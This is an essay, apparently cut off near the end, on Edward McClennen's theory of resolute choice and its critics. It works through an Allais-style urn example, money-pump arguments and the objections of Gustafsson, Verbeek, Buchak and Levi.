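# Critiques of Edward McClennen's Resolute Choice

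## What resolute choice is and which problem it answers

Resolute choice is a theory of how a rational person makes decisions over time. According to the theory, a rational agent may adopt a plan and later carry it out even when, without the plan, she would prefer to do something else. The American philosopher Edward McClennen (1936–2013) developed the theory. He worked on the foundations of decision theory and game theory and taught at Washington University in St. Louis, Bowling Green, the London School of Economics and Syracuse, among other places (Leiter Reports, *In Memoriam*, 2013). He used the term in the title of a 1988 article and gave the full statement of the theory in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990).

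Decision theory studies how a person's beliefs and preferences should fit together and guide her choices. Much of it deals with one choice at a time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve a person badly even when each looks sensible on its own. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz distinguished people who fail to foresee this problem from people who foresee it and plan around it. McClennen added the person who makes a plan and sticks to it. Some critics have replied that it is irrational to act against one's present preference, and Isaac Levi argued that an agent does not control now what she will choose later.

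### A choice in two stages

Suppose an agent draws one ball from an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she receives $1 million. If it is white, she must choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Before the draw, she may instead pay a small fee to skip it and receive $1 million for certain.

A diagram of such a sequence of choices and chance events, with an outcome at the end of each path, is a decision tree. A plan is a specification, made at the start, of what to choose at each later choice point that the plan allows one to reach. Here the agent has three courses to compare:

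- The safe plan is to draw and, if the ball is white, take the sure million. It yields $1 million whatever happens.
- The gambling plan is to draw and, if the ball is white, gamble. It yields $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.01.
- Paying the fee yields slightly less than $1 million whatever happens.

At the start, she ranks the safe plan first, paying the fee second and the gambling plan last. She values a certain million more than a plan that is ten times as likely to yield five million as nothing. But if she draws a white ball and has to choose, she prefers the gamble to the sure million.

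No agent can have both preferences and satisfy the independence axiom, the principle of expected utility theory that a preference between two gambles is unchanged when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The safe plan is an 0.11 chance of the sure million mixed with an 0.89 chance of $1 million. The gambling plan is an 0.11 chance of the gamble, mixed with the same 0.89 chance of $1 million. If she prefers the gamble to the sure million, she should prefer the gambling plan to the safe plan. The arithmetic of expected utility gives the same result. Write u for the utility of an amount in millions. To rank the safe plan above the gambling plan, an expected utility maximizer needs

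u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides and dividing by 0.11 leaves

u(1) > (10/11) u(5) + (1/11) u(0),

and anyone of whom this is true takes the sure million when the ball is white.

The numbers come from the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to the gambling plan's mixture of prizes, but also prefer a 0.10 chance of $5 million to a 0.11 chance of $1 million, which together violate independence. Many of them might still want the sure million after drawing the white ball, but they would then reverse themselves in a different tree. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito presents an argument by the economist Mark Machina that uses this second tree, which is identical to the first except that an orange ball pays nothing. There a person with the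 Allais preferences plans to gamble, but if she prefers the sure million in a straight choice, she will drop that plan when the ball is white. She therefore reverses herself in one of the two trees, whichever option she prefers in a straight choice.

### What three agents do

A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. The safe plan looks best, so she declines the fee and draws. If the ball is white, she now prefers the gamble and takes it. She ends up following the gambling plan, which she ranked last. Setting out on a plan that one will later prefer to abandon, and will abandon, is called dynamic inconsistency.

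A trader can make money from her. Suppose she starts with a ticket for the gambling plan. She will pay a fee to exchange it for the safe plan, since she prefers the safe plan even after paying the fee. If the ball is then white, she will pay a little more to turn her sure million back into the gamble. Whatever the ball's colour and the gamble's outcome, she ends up with less than if she had kept her first ticket. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and some take it to show that the preferences behind it are irrational. Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments. In the chapter *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective* (1990), McClennen grants that naive agents who violate independence can typically be exploited in this way, but he denies that the violation alone makes them exploitable.

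A sophisticated agent predicts what she will prefer at later choice points and chooses the best course now given those predictions. She works by backward induction, settling the last choice first and moving back to the beginning. She predicts that she will gamble if the ball is white, so she rules out the safe plan because she would not carry it out. That leaves the gambling plan and the fee, and she pays the fee because she prefers it.

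The resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even when she would otherwise prefer to deviate. She declines the fee and draws, and if the ball is white, she takes the million.

| | Orange ball (0.89) | White ball, gamble would win (0.10) | White ball, gamble would lose (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Sophisticated agent | $1 million less the fee | $1 million less the fee | $1 million less the fee |
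| Resolute agent | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Paying the fee is dominated by the safe plan, meaning that it is worse whatever happens. In every column, the sophisticated agent ends up with less than the resolute agent by exactly the fee. The naive agent does better than the resolute agent in one column and worse in another, so whether she has chosen badly depends on whether we judge by her ranking before the draw or her preference after it. Paying the fee is worse by either standard, because both before and after the draw the agent would rather have a million than a million less the fee.

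McClennen's case rests on comparisons of this kind. In the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he says it is central to his argument that a sophisticated agent will sometimes select a dominated plan. He imagines an entrepreneur who offers, for a modest fee, to do for the agent what she does not trust herself to do. She accepts, though she would do better, however events turn out, by "simply serving (without a fee) as his own agent". McClennen also states the obvious reply, that if the agent will gamble when the time comes, the safe plan was never open to her, so she loses nothing by passing it over. The force of the comparison therefore depends on whether people can carry out such resolutions.

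The fee resembles the ropes in the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens and still get home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses that story to introduce sophisticated choice, but warns that resolute and sophisticated choice do not differ in this kind of case. The sirens' song changes what Ulysses wants, whereas the agent with the urn has the same attitudes to money and risk after the draw as before it. Only the possibilities still open to her have changed. In the chapter *Connections* (1990), McClennen explicitly offered resolute choice as a solution to "a very specific problem", the dynamic inconsistency that threatens an agent whose way of evaluating gambles does not fit expected utility theory. Other writers have applied the idea more widely, for instance to addicts and dieters, whose tastes do shift.

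### Which assumption each agent drops

Two assumptions conflict in the example. The first is separability, which says that preferences at a choice point depend only on what can still happen from there, not on earlier plans or events. McClennen's version, as Lotito sets it out, compares the choice point with a problem that has no history. If the agent satisfies separability, she finds acceptable at the white ball exactly what she would have found acceptable if someone had simply offered her the sure million or the gamble.

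The decision theorist Howard Raiffa illustrated the appeal of this in 1968 with an urn of the same composition. At 8.55 the agent announces what she will choose if she draws a white ball. At 9.00 she draws one, and at 9.05 she chooses. Should her choice depend on what she would have won with an orange ball? Should it differ from her announcement, which was already about drawing a white ball? It is natural to answer no to both questions, and anyone who does cannot have the Allais preferences.

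The other assumption, reduction to normal form, is that an agent should evaluate a sequence of choices as if it were one choice among whole plans at the start. If a machine had three buttons, one for each plan, and made all the later moves for her, our agent would press the button for the safe plan. An agent who accepts reduction to normal form chooses in the tree as she would at the machine.

The naive agent keeps both assumptions. Reduction to normal form leads her to set out on the safe plan, but separability leads her to gamble when the ball is white, so she departs from her own plan. McClennen proved a general version of this result, which he uses in the chapter *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990). If an agent violates independence, keeps both assumptions, and ranks one-off gambles by their prizes and probabilities, she will be dynamically inconsistent in some decision tree,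 so she has to give something up.

The sophisticated agent keeps separability but gives up reduction to normal form. She would choose the safe plan at the machine but pays the fee in the tree, although each course leads to the same prizes with the same probabilities in both. The resolute agent keeps reduction to normal form by giving up separability. After the white ball is drawn, she takes the million, although she would have chosen the gamble if she had been made the same offer without any earlier stages.

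Authors define dynamic consistency differently, which can make the literature look more divided than it is. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, writes that sophisticated agents violate dynamic consistency because they do not choose in the tree as they would in a one-shot version of the tree. This standard is close to what McClennen means by reduction to normal form. Lotito writes that sophisticated agents satisfy dynamic consistency because they do what they planned to do.

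Machina rejected separability, natural as Raiffa's answers seem, because he thought a risk still matters after the agent has come through it. It can still affect how she evaluates her remaining options. On this view, after drawing a white ball, she still compares the safe plan as a whole with the gambling plan as a whole, and still ranks the safe plan higher. Machina also complained, in a passage that *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes, that the argument from inconsistency relies on a dynamic form of "the very separability" that people who violate independence reject. The complaint is fair, because someone who violates independence already lets the prize for an orange ball affect how she ranks options for a white one, and it begs the question to assume that she must stop once the ball is drawn. But it leaves open whether she is right to do this in the first place. McClennen's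 comparison with the fee is meant to supply a positive reason to give up separability, by showing that an agent who does so can do better, by her own lights, than one who keeps it.

### Two readings of resoluteness

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, distinguishes two accounts of what goes on in the resolute agent when she takes the million. He first makes clear that adopting a plan doesn't bind her the way pressing a button on the machine would. She could still gamble once the white ball comes up, but she doesn't, because she is resolute.

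On one reading, this is because adopting the safe plan changes her later preferences. When the white ball is drawn, she prefers the million, so she takes it. On the other reading, she would still rather gamble, but she takes the million because her commitment to the plan overrides her preference. Someone watching her could not tell which reading is correct. On both readings she violates separability as McClennen defines it, because the definition concerns which options she finds acceptable at the choice point, and she accepts the million where she would have refused it in a fresh choice.

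Rabinowicz takes McClennen to favour the second reading, adding "if I understand him correctly". He also reports that McClennen did not think adopting a plan by itself binds the later self, and instead justified compliance on the grounds that the plan is a reasonable compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves. Rabinowicz's caution is understandable, because some phrases in the book fit either reading. McClennen writes of treating the evaluation made at the start as "dispositive of evaluation in the future", which could mean that it overrides the later preference or that it replaces it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the philosopher Adrian Piper uses McClennen's description of the earlier self as a "controlling self" and argues that the agent's early deliberation produces a rule that shapes her later preferences, which is nearer to the first reading.

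Rabinowicz's interpretation seems the better one. If the plan had already brought the later self's preferences into line, there would be no conflict for a compromise to settle. This interpretation also exposes McClennen to the charge of recommending action against one's own preference, which the first reading avoids. Rabinowicz's own alternative, wise choice, uses the possibility that a plan changes what the agent later prefers.

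## Whether a plan can outweigh a present preference

The most common objection to resolute choice is a dilemma. Take the agent who planned to accept the sure million and has now drawn the white ball. If adopting the plan has changed her preference, she now prefers the million and takes it for the same reason that anyone takes what they prefer, so she needs no special principle of resoluteness. If it has not, she still prefers the gamble, and taking the million looks irrational. It is also hard to explain why she would take it, since only her own past decision keeps her from gambling.

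McClennen discusses a more general form of the dilemma in "The Rationality of Being Guided by Rules", his chapter in Mele and Rawling's *The Oxford Handbook of Rationality* (2004). He considers a person who follows a rule only for the benefits it brings. If she has a better option than the one the rule requires, following the rule is irrational. If she has no better option, she should do what the rule requires because it is her best option, and the rule adds nothing. Scott Shapiro, who studied with Levi, centred his dissertation, *Rules and Practical Reasoning* (1996), on the same dilemma. A plan works like a rule that an agent makes for herself, so the dilemma applies to plans too.

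### Gustafsson's case against resoluteness

The urn with its fee has the structure of what Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), calls the Independence Money Pump. He concludes from the sophisticated agent's payment that her preferences are irrational. But his argument assumes separability, which a resolute agent rejects. This gives him a particular reason to press the objection, since he has to show that an agent cannot rationally avoid the payment by being resolute.

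Gustafsson distinguishes several accounts of resoluteness. On what he calls the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows her plan although she prefers not to. He thinks this is irrational because the descriptions of the outcomes should already include everything she cares about. If she cares about keeping to her resolutions, the description of taking the million should include that. If she still prefers the gamble when the descriptions are complete, she has no reason left to take the million.

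On the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to take on different preferences to escape a money pump, her original preferences still look irrational. He adds that the original decision tree has no option to revise one's preferences. Declining the fee while resolving to take the million is a different act from merely declining the fee, so it should have its own branch. We can then imagine a penalty for choosing that branch. If the penalty is large enough, the agent will not choose it, and she still faces her original problem.

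The point about cost counts against the claim that resoluteness protects an agent in every possible decision tree. McClennen does not need that claim, because a resolution that costs more than the fee is not worth making. The objection that she gives up some of her original preferences is more serious, but it is not obviously right. If someone offered her the same choice with no earlier plan, she would still gamble. She prefers the million only when the choice comes at the end of a plan she made before the draw.

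Gustafsson deals with this possibility separately, as the Fine-Grained Approach. Here the agent at the white ball compares "taking the million and keeping to the plan" with "gambling and abandoning the plan", and prefers the first. She acts on her preference, but Gustafsson denies that it is rational, because any reasons she had for adopting the plan no longer apply and having adopted it is not itself a reason. He says something similar about an agent who wants, for its own sake, to avoid being exploited. Once she has lost the chance to keep something for free, the loss is a sunk cost, and she should ignore it.

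The dilemma therefore depends on whether an earlier plan can give the agent a reason to take the million once she has drawn the white ball. If it can, she may rationally prefer the million, and it matters less whether we say the reason changes her preference or outweighs it. Otherwise, neither description shows that taking the million is rational.

### McClennen's reply

McClennen agrees that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out. In the 2004 chapter, he discusses a worry about "bootstrapping" raised by Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on intention. If merely intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, she could create reasons out of nothing. McClennen accepts this and looks for the reason in whatever led her to make the commitment.

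In the chapter, McClennen also says that his 1990 book treated commitment as an act of will that causes the agent's later preferences to change. When the time comes, she prefers overall to comply, though she still feels tempted, in the sense that she would prefer to deviate if she had made no commitment. This counts against Rabinowicz's reading, on which the agent still prefers the gamble and her commitment overrides that preference. It also shows how one theory can include both a change of preference and a compromise. The compromise settles a conflict between what the earlier self wants and what the later self would want without the plan, and the benefit of settling it is supposed to explain why a rational agent's preference would change. The philosopher David Gauthier, who developed his own version of resolute choice, rejected the idea that commitment changes preferences. By 2004 McClennen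 thought it more pressing to explain what reason the agent has to comply.

McClennen had given an answer in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993). There he distinguishes a resolute agent who tyrannises over her later selves from one who cooperates with them, and he defends only the second. He borrows a comparison from the economist Menahem Yaari, who noted that an agent whose preferences shift over time is in much the same position as several people with different interests. When each person simply responds to what the others will do, they can all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. Similarly, an agent's choices can leave every one of her selves worse off than it might have been. McClennen's resolute agent rejects any plan with this defect, which in the urn example rules out paying the fee.

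Decision theorists tell naive agents to become sophisticated because sophisticated agents do better, and they assume that an agent who understands this can change her ways. McClennen argues that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones, so the same reasoning should lead a sophisticated agent to become resolute. Only her own disposition to reconsider the safe plan keeps her from following it, and this gives her a reason to change that disposition. He allows that a resolute agent may drop her plan if events turn out differently from what she expected, although a white ball would not count, since the plan already provides for it. He also grants that the case for resoluteness is weaker for an agent who doubts her own capacity to choose rationally.

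According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen argues in his essay "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules" (1997) that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. She can do so because coordinating her choices saves resources that she values at both times. Piper notes that McClennen also says weakness of will can be understood as a "sign of imperfect rationality". On this view, a person who gives in and gambles has reasoned badly, whereas on the standard view she has simply acted on her preference.

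McClennen states the comparison most openly in the 2004 chapter. He grants that the later self could do better still by deviating, but says that she does better by complying than she could have hoped to do had she been unwilling to comply. His example is two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The farmer with the later crop would gladly help with the earlier harvest if he could count on help in return. Once the early crop is in, its owner would save work by staying at home. But if his neighbour had known he was the sort of person who would do that, he would have had no help with his own harvest. McClennen thinks this gives the first farmer a practical reason to return the help.

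### Does the agent with the white ball gain?

By complying, the agent keeps the fee that she would otherwise have paid, so in that sense she gains, but the result depends on what we compare compliance with. Once she holds the white ball, she would have been happier still if her earlier self had been naive, because she would then be free to gamble. Now suppose that nobody offers her the chance to pay a fee, so she has to draw. If she is unwilling to comply, she ends up with the gamble, which is what she wants after drawing the white ball. Complying would only leave her with something she likes less. Her earlier self still ranks the safe plan first, but McClennen's argument gives her later self no reason to respect that ranking. His argument works only where both selves prefer the plan to what would happen without resoluteness, which is a narrower range of cases than the definition of resolute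 choice suggests.

In *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), Bruno Verbeek attributes an even stricter condition to McClennen: resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on which outcome is best. Read literally, this would exclude the urn example, because one self ranks the safe plan first and the other ranks the gamble first. They agree only that a million is better than a million less the fee. The condition in the 2004 chapter is weaker, requiring only that both selves gain.

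Gustafsson also has an answer to this kind of argument. When the agent adopts the plan, she compares it with what she would get without it, and she prefers the plan. When she is holding the white ball, the alternative to complying is the gamble, and she prefers the gamble. Pointing out that the plan is better than an option she no longer has does not help. Gustafsson seems right about what the agent achieves by complying at that moment, because she has already saved the fee and will keep that saving whatever she does next.

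McClennen has to say that the agent's reasons concern the whole sequence of choices, not just the last one. He calls this "a more global or holistic way of thinking about consequential benefits" and supports it with the example of a rule against reopening settled questions. Such a rule saves time and effort only if the person does not check in each case whether it is worth following. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz would say that the rule gives her an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The example is persuasive, but someone who follows the rule does not know whether she is passing up something better, and finding out would use up the time and effort the rule saves. In the urn case, the agent with the white ball already knows that she would prefer the gamble if she had no plan, and she loses nothing by acting on that knowledge.

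### Whether doing better is enough

McClennen's general position, which he called pragmatic foundationalism, is that we should judge methods of choice by how well they serve the agent's own goals. Verbeek takes this to mean that success is both necessary and sufficient to show that a method is rational, and he argues that it is neither.

Verbeek illustrates the problem with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. An eccentric millionaire will give you a million dollars if you now form the plan to drink a toxin tomorrow, which will make you ill for a day or two. The money depends only on forming the plan, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. The millionaire will believe only a resolute agent, so being resolute earns you the money. A critic can say that this benefit is the wrong kind of support for resoluteness, much as a belief's being profitable is the wrong kind of reason to hold it. Verbeek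 gives the example of a person in Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the Communist Party claimed, even though her safety would be no evidence that the claims were true.

Verbeek thinks the comparison with belief holds generally. Good methods of forming beliefs aim at truth but sometimes miss it, so a rational belief can be false and a true belief can be irrational. He thinks methods of choice are related to success in the same way. He concedes that a person should not keep using a method when she realises it leads to failure. Success is therefore relevant, but we need further arguments to show that a more successful method is the rational one.

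Part of this objection, that a good result often reflects good luck, does not apply to the urn example, where the resolute agent's advantage over the sophisticated one does not depend on luck. The toxin puzzle is harder to answer. It separates the benefits of being a resolute person from the reasons for carrying out a particular resolution, and Gustafsson's argument relies on the same distinction.

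Verbeek proposes asking why an agent's preferences shift before deciding how she should plan. One of his examples is an agent who always tries to minimize her greatest possible regret. She can choose lottery B now, or pass it up and choose between A and C later. The payoffs depend on which of three events occurs.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, all three available | Greatest regret, only A and C available |
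|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

At first A looks best to a person who cares about regret. Once she has passed up B, she no longer counts the $10 that B would have paid in event 1, and C looks better than A. Verbeek argues that she should be resolute and take A. Because she cares about regret, she cares about what she could have had, so she should go on counting B after it has gone. He reaches different conclusions in his other examples. A person who might become addicted to a drug should be sophisticated and avoid it, since she may lack the willpower to stop. A boy who finds girls disgusting, and expects to change his mind in a year or so, should be naive and do nothing to prevent the change.

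On this approach, the case for resoluteness in the urn example depends on how the agent evaluates risk. If a risk still matters to her after she has come through it, as Machina thought it could, she has a reason to take the million even when there is no fee to save. If she cares only about the risks still ahead of her, she has no such reason.

### Buchak's risk-weighted agents

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak gives a detailed account of how an agent might evaluate risk in a way that violates independence. The book's sixth chapter deals with choice over time. She later defended the account against criticism from Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

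Expected utility theory combines how much an agent values each outcome with how likely she thinks it is. Buchak adds a third element, which is how much weight the agent gives to what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. Suppose a gamble has outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

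The agent is sure to do at least as well as the worst outcome, so the calculation starts there. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's standard example is an agent, Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Squaring makes any probability between 0 and 1 smaller, so Rhoda gives uncertain improvements less weight than an expected utility maximizer would.

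Give Rhoda utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Before the draw, the safe plan is worth 1. The gambling plan offers a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it is worth

0 + (0.99)² × 1 + (0.10)² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

After a white ball, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million and is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Suppose the fee reduces the value of a guaranteed $1 million to 0.995.

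| | Before the draw | At the white ball |
|---|---|---|
| Take the million if the ball is white | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble if the ball is white | 0.9901 | about 1.65 |
| Pay the fee | 0.995 | no longer available |

Rhoda, the agent with the urn, rejects the gambling plan before the draw because its 0.01 chance of getting nothing lowers its value by about 0.02, while its 0.10 chance of the larger prize adds only 0.01. After a white ball, she prefers to gamble because the chance of the larger prize is more than nine-tenths, and squaring reduces that proportionally much less than it reduces 0.10. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would value the gambling plan at 1.09 before the draw and so choose it.

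The figures also show how uneven McClennen's compromise is. He asks only that both selves gain, and they do, but at the white ball Rhoda is just 0.005 better off than if she had paid the fee, and she gives up about 0.65 by not gambling. A larger fee would not change this much. Before the draw she would never pay a fee that left her with less than 0.9901, so her later self can gain at most 0.0099 from the arrangement.

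Buchak accepts that Rhoda would be irrational if she chose naively, but claims that she would not be if she were resolute or sophisticated. A resolute Rhoda carries out the safe plan, which nothing dominates. A sophisticated Rhoda pays the fee. The safe plan dominates paying the fee, but it is not available to her. Buchak compares her to someone who pays full price for baseball tickets because she has no coupon. Buying them with a coupon would have been better wherever she sat, but she has made no mistake.

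Briggs objected to the defence of sophisticated choice in 2015. Briggs's example offers Rhoda a small bonus for learning something about the state of the world before she chooses, instead of charging her a fee for not drawing, as the urn example does. The sophisticated Rhoda turns down the bonus and the information because she knows how she would choose once she had it. Yet she could have ended up with the same prospect plus the bonus by accepting the information and then making the right choice, and she was able to take each of these steps when the time came. Briggs concludes that the better strategy was available to her, even if she could not choose all of it at any single moment. If so, the sophisticated Rhoda picks a dominated option after all, and only the resolute Rhoda escapes criticism.

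Buchak replies that Briggs combines two incompatible pictures of an agent. On one picture, a person is a series of "time-slices", each making its own decisions. A time-slice can influence later ones through rewards, penalties or habits, much as one person can influence another, but it cannot choose for them. Sophisticated choice makes sense on this picture, but a strategy that takes several time-slices to carry out is not an option for any of them. On the other picture, the agent is the whole person extended over time, who chooses between whole strategies. The better strategy is then available, but it would be strange for her to treat her later choices as fixed, as a sophisticated agent does. Buchak sees no reason to both accept sophisticated choice and count the better strategy as available.

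She tests the reply by imagining two people in place of the two time-slices. One Rhoda decides whether to accept the information, and another makes the later choice. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, and they end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Most game theorists would call this unfortunate but not irrational, since "there is no one for whom it is irrational". A minority think both people have chosen irrationally, but they usually also think that people can settle on a joint plan and each do their part, which means they accept a form of resolute choice for groups.

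Buchak's reply shows that Briggs needs a further argument about what counts as an option. But it also means, as Buchak acknowledges, that anyone who favours sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy over time has to reject her theory. How much she needs resoluteness therefore depends on which view of the agent is correct. If a person is a series of time-slices, Rhoda can pay the fee without being irrational, and Buchak does not need resolute choice. If a person is more unified than a group of people, the sophisticated defence fails and her theory depends entirely on the resolute one. Buchak does not decide between these views, though she says that resolute choice may be the best option for those who believe in this unity.

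That would be a different foundation from McClennen's compromise. If a single agent chooses a strategy once and for all, there is no later self to persuade, and it does not matter whether there was a fee to save. But Rhoda's preference for the safe plan before the draw and her preference for the gamble at the white ball both belong to the same extended person. Anyone who defends resoluteness this way must still explain why her slight preference before the draw should settle what she does, when her preference at the moment she acts is much stronger.

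## Levi's objection: a later choice is not an option now

Buchak's two pictures of the agent differ on what Rhoda can choose before the draw. The Columbia philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent controls only the choice in front of her. She can predict her later choices but cannot make them yet.

In *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, Levi (1991) describes an agent who starts with two options, A and B. If she chooses A, she will certainly face a later choice between 1 and 2. Levi treats this later choice as a consequence of A, much as a prize would be, and not as part of it. The urn example has the same form. Before the draw, the agent can pay the fee or decline it. If she declines and draws a white ball, she will have to choose between the million and the gamble, but she cannot now choose "decline the fee and later take the million".

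In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) also holds that an agent should be certain that she will carry out any of her options if she chooses it. So an agent who thinks she might gamble after drawing a white ball cannot count the safe plan among her options.

One can infer a dilemma for resolute choice from this position. If the agent controls the whole path before the draw, choosing the safe plan settles everything, as pressing a button on the machine would, and she has nothing left to be resolute about when the white ball appears. If she will still have to choose at that point, she cannot choose the safe plan now, even though it would be better than paying the fee.

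Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answers an objection close to the first half of this dilemma, without attributing it to Levi. The objection is that if an agent can simply choose a course of action and follow it, the tree should show this as a separate first move, and resolute choice just changes the problem. Rabinowicz replies that a resolute agent "is not a robot" and makes a new decision at each step of her plan, when she could still deviate. This is a fair description of how people carry out plans, but if she can still deviate, her choice before the draw does not guarantee that she will take the million, and she faces the second half of the dilemma.

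The second half is weaker than it looks, because an agent can lack control over a later choice and still know what it will be. If a reliable friend were going to choose for her after the draw, she would decline the fee even though she didn't control the friend's choice. Likewise, if she is confident that she will take the million once she has resolved to, she has good reason to make the resolution and decline the fee. The safe plan is still not an option in Levi's sense, but she can expect the same result. Rabinowicz's wise choice uses predictions of this kind.

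### Deliberation and prediction

Levi also holds that deliberation crowds out prediction: an agent cannot use predictions about which option she will take while she is still deciding between her options. Suppose she prefers a to b, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses a. She should be willing to pay up to $10 for it, because she can make sure of winning by choosing a. If her betting odds measure her beliefs, she must already be certain that she will choose a. But then b is no longer a real possibility for her, and she has nothing to decide. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her current options. He does allow her to assign probabilities to acts she does not now control, so before the draw she may predict what she will do if the ball is white.

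### A money pump that foresight does not stop

McClennen thought money pumps work only against short-sighted agents. Rabinowicz agreed in 1995, but in 1997 he found one that works against a sophisticated agent.

The agent in his example prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, so her preferences run in a circle. Such preferences can arise naturally. Suppose x, y and z are boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball, and the agent cannot see small differences in shade. She can tell x from y only by the blue balls, and y's is nicer. She can tell y from z only by the green balls, and z's is nicer. She can tell z from x only by the red balls, and x's is nicer.

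She starts with x, and a trader offers to replace it with y for $1. If she accepts, he offers to replace y with z for another $1, and then z with x for a third. The payments are too small to change her preferences between the boxes. In the traditional version, the trader leaves as soon as she refuses an offer. A sophisticated agent works backwards. She would accept the third offer, since she prefers x to z. If she accepted the second offer, she would therefore end up with x less $3, and she prefers y less $1 to that. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with y less $1, which she prefers to x.

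Rabinowicz makes the trader persistent. The trader makes three offers whatever happens, and if the agent refuses one, he repeats it at the next stage. The result now depends only on how many times the agent trades.

| Number of trades | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | x |
| One | y less $1 |
| Two | z less $2 |
| Three | x less $3 |

She prefers each result to the one above it, although she also prefers x to x less $3. At the last stage, she will trade whatever she is holding, because she prefers what the trade gives her. She can predict this at the second stage, where refusing would only mean making one trade fewer in total, so she trades there too. At the first stage, she therefore expects to trade at both later stages whatever she does. If she refuses, she will end up with z less $2, and if she accepts, with x less $3. She prefers x less $3, so she accepts and pays $3 to get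 back the box she started with.

Foresight does not help her because refusing an offer no longer stops the trader from making more. The result holds for longer preference cycles and more rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

One can object that this backward induction requires her to assume, when she considers refusing the first offer, that she would still choose rationally after a refusal that was irrational by her own standards. Rabinowicz thinks that in a short sequence she could treat the refusal as an isolated mistake. He also describes a case that needs a weaker assumption. The trader now pays her $1 for each exchange but offers the boxes in the opposite order, so that each exchange gives her something she likes less. He leaves if she refuses. Accepting all three offers would bring her back to x with $3 more. But she would refuse the third offer if she reached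 it, so she would also refuse the second, and she therefore refuses the first and earns nothing. Like the agent who pays the fee at the urn, she passes up a sequence of choices that would certainly have left her better off, because she predicts that she would not complete it.

### Levi's answer: a tax on preferences

Levi (2002) argues in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* that money pumps do not show what their inventors intended, namely that certain preferences lead an agent to choose a dominated option when a better one is available. In Rabinowicz's example, the agent at the first stage can accept or refuse the first offer, but he "has no control then over what he will choose later". Refusing all three offers would be better than accepting all three, but he cannot choose to refuse all three at any single stage. He therefore never rejects an available option that dominates the one he takes.

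Levi grants that the agent pays for having circular preferences, and he compares the payments to a tax. If she changed her preferences to avoid the tax, she would be like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Changing them might sometimes be a good idea, but Levi denies that rationality requires it. He thinks circular preferences are irrational for a different reason, which is that when an agent has to choose among x, y and z all at once, she prefers one of the others to whichever she picks. Rabinowicz replies that one of the three might still be acceptable when all three are available. McClennen needs a similar claim if a resolute agent with circular preferences is to have a plan to adopt, and he assumed that a reasonable way of evaluating options always leaves at least one acceptable.

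The tax comparison also weakens McClennen's complaint against the sophisticated agent at the urn. She predicts that if she declines the fee and draws a white ball, she will gamble. Declining would then give her more than paying if the ball is orange or the gamble wins, but nothing if the gamble loses, so neither option dominates the other. The safe plan dominates paying the fee, but on Levi's view she cannot choose that plan before the draw. The fee is a tax on her attitude to risk, and paying it does not show that she has chosen badly.

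An example about belief makes it easier to accept that a person can pay such a tax without being irrational. An agent fears that someone will brainwash her overnight and make her too sceptical about some claim. She thinks there is a one in five chance that her confidence in the claim will fall to a half or less, and that if it does, the claim will still be three-quarters likely to be true. Today a bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair:

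- A $1 bet pays $5 if her confidence falls.
- A $15 bet pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her confidence does not fall.

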